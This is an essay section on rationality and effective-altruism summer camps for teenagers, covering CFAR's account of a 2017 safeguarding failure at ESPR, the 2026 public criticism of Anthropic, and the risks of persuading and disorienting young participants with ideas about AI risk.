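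A founder has less room to change history in 2026 than in 2010 because so many rich companies are already competing. But Anthropic started more than five years after OpenAI and went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, so a late entrant can still matter. Critics therefore have a fairly weak historical reason to fear the average student and a better one to fear a very rare student. They can't estimate from this history how rare such a student is, because the three companies came from a single chain of events, under conditions that will not return.

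### Is Anthropic a cost or a benefit?

The participant who began the March exchange counted all three companies among the movement's harms. Others would count Anthropic among its achievements. A reader who disagreed with Ngo argued that Anthropic has done more good alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place, and is likely to support efforts to pause. Ngo himself credits Anthropic for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out.

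On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed the statement within a week.

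The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed, though he and Verdon are unlikely to want the same thing from Anthropic. Other signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI; and Irving, who had helped to bring large language models to DeepMind.

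A list of signatures does not measure anything, and the charge could be true even if Anthropic is safer than its rivals. The signatories say that those rivals are racing too, and that they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its reviewers also criticised the industry's turn to military work, and named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had gradually dropped their earlier bans on it.

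If Anthropic had never existed, its researchers and customers might have gone to a more careless company, or other companies might have been under less pressure to hurry. Links to the safety movement don't guarantee that a company will be careful, since Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI.

The organisation that led the campaign evidently does not see this history as a reason to stop recruiting. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the statement, still links to the center's field-building projects in the menu at the top of the page.

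## What risks do the programmes pose to the participants?

A camp could harm the teenagers who attend it even if it did nothing to speed up AI. Staff might abuse them, or the organisers might supervise them badly. Adults they admire might draw them into beliefs and careers they would not otherwise have chosen. Students might also go home frightened of the future, or give up things they enjoy in order to work on AI. The most detailed evidence is about supervision, because CFAR published an account of a serious failure at ESPR in 2017.

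### What went wrong at ESPR

CFAR helped to run ESPR that year. One of the people it allowed to assist at the camp later faced several public accusations of abuse, which CFAR considers credible.

CFAR wrote in March 2019 that it had not known of any such accusations when it chose the camp's staff. But many of its employees had found the man manipulative at times and often dismissive of ordinary ethics. They had kept him away from some CFAR events, but had no consistent policy. CFAR calls it "an obvious error" that they ignored these observations when they picked staff for a youth programme.

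The man invited a student, who was a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent the trip, but by then the student had decided not to go. The student does not feel harmed, and CFAR believes no student was harmed.

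Someone who later heard about the episode from people at the camp was almost certain that the staff would have stopped the student from leaving. That may be true, and several staff members did object, which counts in their favour. But a critic asked why people should judge CFAR differently because the student happened to refuse. I think they shouldn't, because the organisers should never have left the decision to a teenager.

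CFAR did not invite the man to any more youth programmes, but he could still attend other events. In January 2018 one of his former partners took allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could come to its events. The panel consisted of two outside volunteers and a CFAR employee. In April it advised against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agreed. To protect people's privacy, the panel had left the allegations out of its report, which mostly repeated the man's own version of events. CFAR later said that its leaders should have noticed this.

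Three people published their allegations online that September. CFAR then provisionally banned the man and disbanded the panel. It also told ESPR's students and their parents about the allegations, roughly a year after the camp. In November CFAR made the ban permanent and announced stricter selection and reference checks for staff and volunteers, and limits on who could attend its events. The employee who had passed on the man's request left that month and may not work or volunteer for CFAR again. CFAR later made it easier for employees to veto an invitation.

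CFAR said it had spent a lot of time improving its workshops and very little vetting the people who helped at them. Nobody had looked up the man's old writings online. Doing so might have revealed that several earlier communities had thrown him out. CFAR also thought he had worked hard to manipulate its staff in particular, and concluded that it needed procedures that work even when somebody is manipulating the people who follow them.

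Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* gave the risk of abuse a single sentence. A commenter thought it deserved much more, because one of the only two programmes of this kind had let abuse happen, which the commenter called "a terrible track record". The commenter wanted strong assurance that the organisers had learned their lesson before anyone started more camps.

### What protects students now

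The new rules were CFAR's, and a different organisation has run ESPR since 2019, so they may no longer apply there. Both FABRIC camps tell parents that a member of the team meets every minor at the airport, and that some staff have certificates in first aid and crisis intervention. One of ESPR's instructors is a licensed family therapist who works with young people in his day job. Neither camp accepts anyone under sixteen, though PAIR says this is because of a venue restriction.

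These measures should help a student who falls ill, gets lost or has a panic attack, but they would not have kept the man out of ESPR in 2017. That takes reference checks, a ban on private trips with staff, rules about contact with students after the camp, and someone outside the organisation to whom students can complain. FABRIC's advice to parents mentions none of these. Neither does SPARC's 2026 funding request on Manifund, though a funding request would not be expected to include them. The camps may well have such rules, and if they do, they could easily publish them.

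Many people at PAIR must share bedrooms, because its forty or so students and staff have around twenty between them. Both PAIR and SPARC also mix schoolchildren with university-age students. Such age gaps are common in youth programmes and usually harmless, but they mean that some of the students, as well as the staff, are legally adults.

Even a perfect safety record would be only modestly reassuring. SPARC and the FABRIC camps have taught roughly 850 students. If none of those students had ever come to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 850, or about one student in every nine or ten camps. (This follows from the statistical rule of three, by which one can be 95% confident after *n* cases without an accident that the risk is below 3/*n*.) Actual records are even less reassuring, because many victims of abuse never report it.

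### Impressive adults and demanding ideas

One commenter on Shlegeris's article had gone to ESPR at seventeen and found it "incredibly positive", but felt that reaching out to school pupils was more ethically questionable than recruiting undergraduates, because pupils are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. Pupils meet many such people at the camps. ESPR's instructors include Neel Nanda and a man who once got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A sixteen-year-old who has trained for olympiads for years may take such a person's views on AI as seriously as their views on geometry.

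Someone replied that young people always get their values from somewhere, so the organisers might as well share theirs, provided they do it thoughtfully. One answer was that EA's values are "more totalizing" than most of the alternatives and have a stronger pull. Another was that teenagers don't normally face strong, deliberate persuasion towards any set of ideas, so the ordinary influences on them are not a fair comparison.

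The claim about ordinary influences goes too far, since churches and political parties have youth programmes and many parents are glad to use them. The point about EA's demands on people is harder to dismiss. A chess camp may leave a teenager obsessed with chess, but it does not teach her that playing the violin is a moral mistake. Someone who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone, and that a few gifted people might prevent it, may find it hard to justify doing anything else. Another commenter worried that pupils know less about their own strengths than older people do, and might follow career advice into work they dislike or do poorly.

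Some people in EA would rather not recruit teenagers. In *Joey's quick takes*, a set of short posts on the EA Forum, Joey says that recruiting anyone under twenty makes him cringe. It feels to him like "targeting the young/naive", and he thinks ideas as good as EA's should not need that. Yet he found EA in his early twenties and believes he would have gained a lot from hearing about it as a teenager. Few respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey wished they had heard about EA later. None of this settles whether the outreach is fair to people who would have said no if they had been older.

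### Are the camps open about their purpose?

Persuasion is easier to defend when everyone knows about it beforehand. A counsellor at ESPR in 2017, who had been a student there the year before, wrote afterwards that he had originally wanted the camp to produce people who would work on the problems that EA and the rationality community care about. Other staff had objected. He said the camp mostly did what it had advertised, although two guest speakers talked about EA and existential risk.

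This alarmed a reader who had once helped at holidays run by a Christian organisation, where children learned things like computer programming and many of the staff were really there to make converts. The reader argued that ESPR's staff were free to hope students would become more altruistic, but that if this was the real purpose of a camp advertised as a course in rationality, they were getting students there under false pretences. The counsellor agreed with most of this. He added that during the camp he had only tried to be a good counsellor, and had started thinking about its "impact" when he came to write about it.

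The reader was not fully reassured, because only the views of whoever happened to be on the staff that year had protected the students. With a few more enthusiasts on the staff, the same camp could have become a recruitment drive. Open Philanthropy's hopes for its grants added to this risk while they lasted.

SPARC's policy of not pushing students into any movement is reasonable, but impressive people can influence a teenager without pushing, just by talking over dinner as if AI is the most important thing happening in the world.

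### Parents and the word "convert"

Shlegeris noted that outreach to schools is "politically delicate" but did not discuss parents, which a commenter thought was a serious omission. A teenager who reads about EA might give away her pocket money, move abroad or drop the career her parents wanted for her. Her parents might then protest publicly, and they would have a much stronger claim to be heard than the parents of a twenty-two-year-old. The commenter did not think this ruled out working with schools, and knew a teacher whose EA club at a specialist mathematics school in Britain seemed to be going well.

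That argument treats angry parents mainly as a danger to EA's reputation. More basically, parents are responsible for their child and can only agree to what they know about. A parent who lets a sixteen-year-old fly to another country for a free course in decision-making might reconsider, or might be delighted, if they learned that some of the staff work on preventing human extinction. The camps could easily include this in the information for parents, along with who pays and why.

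Another quarrel was over Shlegeris's statement that young people might be easier to "convert". A commenter advised against the word, saying it could make people uncomfortable and harm EA's reputation. The commenter also thought it reflected a poor way of thinking about outreach, and preferred to give people information that would help them make better decisions "by their own lights". Shlegeris said he had used it as a standard marketing term. Someone objected that in marketing a conversion is a specific act, such as buying a product, and that without one, readers would take the word in its religious sense. They thought the word especially unwise when talking about schoolchildren, given how many cults and near-cults had sprung up in communities close to EA. Another commenter found the discussion silly, and would have thought less of EA if its members had policed each other's language.

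The word matters because it suggests what organisers might count. Further down the same page, someone estimated from the lack of known successes that school programmes had a "conversion rate" below 1%. A commenter who knew ESPR well replied that the camp had changed in various ways and was not trying to maximise anything like that. If so, its organisers are less tempted to press a hesitant student, but a donor who asks them for the number of converts adds to that temptation.

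### Disorientation after learning about AI risk

Anna Salamon, one of SPARC's founders, wrote in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) that she had talked with a few hundred people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI may transform or end civilisation. She guessed that doing so was often "even more disruptive than is losing a childhood religion". Some people no longer felt entitled to rest, or to spend money on small pleasures such as hot cocoa, when so much was at stake.

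Salamon distinguishes reality-revealing puzzles, which teach people about the world, from reality-masking puzzles, which teach them to hide something from themselves. A child whittling a stick, for example, is working on a reality-revealing puzzle, because the child learns how wood behaves. Salamon met the other kind as a mathematics tutor, when she realised after some months that she had unconsciously learned to get her students to act as though they understood her. Anyone who teaches teenagers about AI risk could easily fall into the same habit, and may not notice that two students in a nodding class of thirty are terrified.

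Several people answered Salamon with their own experiences. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and rationality, had gone through most of the disruptions she listed. He traced them to guilt and worthlessness that he already felt, and that the new ideas seemed to justify. He suspected that he would have suffered much less without those feelings. He also thought that self-improvement communities attract people who feel this way, because they seem to offer them a way to redeem themselves. If he is right, the danger is concentrated in a few students, and a short interview is unlikely to identify them.

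Ben Pace, later Habryka's colleague at Lightcone, recalled that at university he would only spend time with people who cared about existential risk. For about six months he began each meeting by listing ten or fifteen possible topics and trying to work out which was the most useful. Many people stopped wanting to see him. He could not explain to his family what he cared about. For his twentieth birthday he gave ten friends a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. He still considers the overall effect on his happiness, friendships and abilities strongly positive, and regards the difficulties as a phase.

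In a less cheerful account, Rose Hadshar writes that people argued her into taking a job she disliked and spending much of her free time on EA. This lasted until a D. H. Lawrence novel convinced her that life was too short to be miserable. Later she tried to take her work more seriously and became stressed and exhausted, even though she knew the risk. Both times she stopped caring about these problems for a while, then gradually returned to them. She thinks she would have done herself much more damage if she had kept going.

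None of these accounts is about a summer camp, and all three people were still involved with the ideas when they wrote. People who left for good would probably give different accounts. Shlegeris suspected that younger people are more vulnerable to this kind of disorientation than older ones. One reason might be that people cope better when they have colleagues who share their worries, as a researcher in Berkeley does. A student who has just come home from camp may know nobody who takes the risk of extinction seriously. Students at ESPR in 2017 often said they had no idea how to explain the camp to their friends and family.

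### Lost hobbies

Shlegeris also feared that people who discover EA very young might become worse thinkers. He had seen people stop doing mathematics for fun because they felt they ought to be learning about AI safety. A teenager who does this misses years of exploring subjects that have no obvious use. It would be bad for alignment research too, which has always needed people who have unusual interests and know a lot of mathematics. He also worried that the rationality community could leave young people feeling cut off from society and less willing to put up with the dull work that gets them good grades and a university place.

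He wrote that the rationality community seems to "really mess people up" at times, sending them down strange paths until they "decide to become monks or something". He did not have the same fear about EA. The commenter who had loved ESPR knew others who had "pretty negative" experiences there, and also blamed the rationality side much more than EA, which the camp had not strongly emphasised. A former organiser of Yale's EA group thought the dangers of teaching rationality alone to school pupils outweighed the benefits. These three people, all sympathetic to EA, were more worried about the rationality teaching, which the camps advertise, whereas most critics worry that the camps are covertly recruiting for EA.

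The programmes cover a wide range of subjects, and ten days of topology, comedy and origami seem more likely to give a student a new hobby than to make her drop one. If her interests do narrow, it will probably happen in the following years, among the friends she made there. The Yale organiser suggested teaching students how to keep their altruism sustainable and why other activities are worth having. This teaching would be free, and it might be more convincing if the instructors had visible hobbies of their own, such as the pigeons, acrobatics and Pokémon fiction listed on ESPR's staff page.

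### What participants say

Former students mostly describe the camps with great affection. *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* is by a longtime LessWrong reader who was surprised by how much it mattered to meet people of the same age who cared about the same things. For a clever, lonely teenager who lives far from any such group, finding a "tribe" may be the best thing the camp provides. When asked how glad they were to have come, 72% of ESPR's 2017 students answered nine or ten out of ten.

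Some of what benefits one student could harm another. Chen learned at SPARC to drop classes and activities that added little to his life, to guard his time aggressively and to consider unconventional paths, such as "essentially dropping out of high school" to train for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That may have been an excellent decision for one of the best young mathematicians in the country, but another sixteen-year-old who copied him might lose her friends and her university place. Blog posts recommending the camp probably leave out such cases, because students who were harmed are unlikely to write them.

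There is very little systematic evidence to set beside these stories. Sempere, who tried to evaluate ESPR, found that a review of the existing evidence would amount to a review of CFAR's evidence about itself. Scores for enjoyment at the end of a camp cannot reveal problems that begin months later, and organisers may never hear about those. Suppose that a camp causes serious distress in 5% of its students, and that one in three of them ever mentions it. The chance that the organisers hear nothing at all about a particular group of thirty is then

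(1 − 0.05/3)³⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so in most years they would honestly believe that everyone was fine.

An anonymous survey a year or two after each camp would help measure these risks. It could cover sleep, schoolwork, old friends, hobbies, relations with parents, and whether the student is glad to have gone. It would have to reach people who have dropped out of the alumni network, since they are the most likely to have had a bad time. The camps could also ask applicants they narrowly rejected the same questions, because many eighteen-year-olds sleep badly and quarrel with their parents whether or not they attend a camp.
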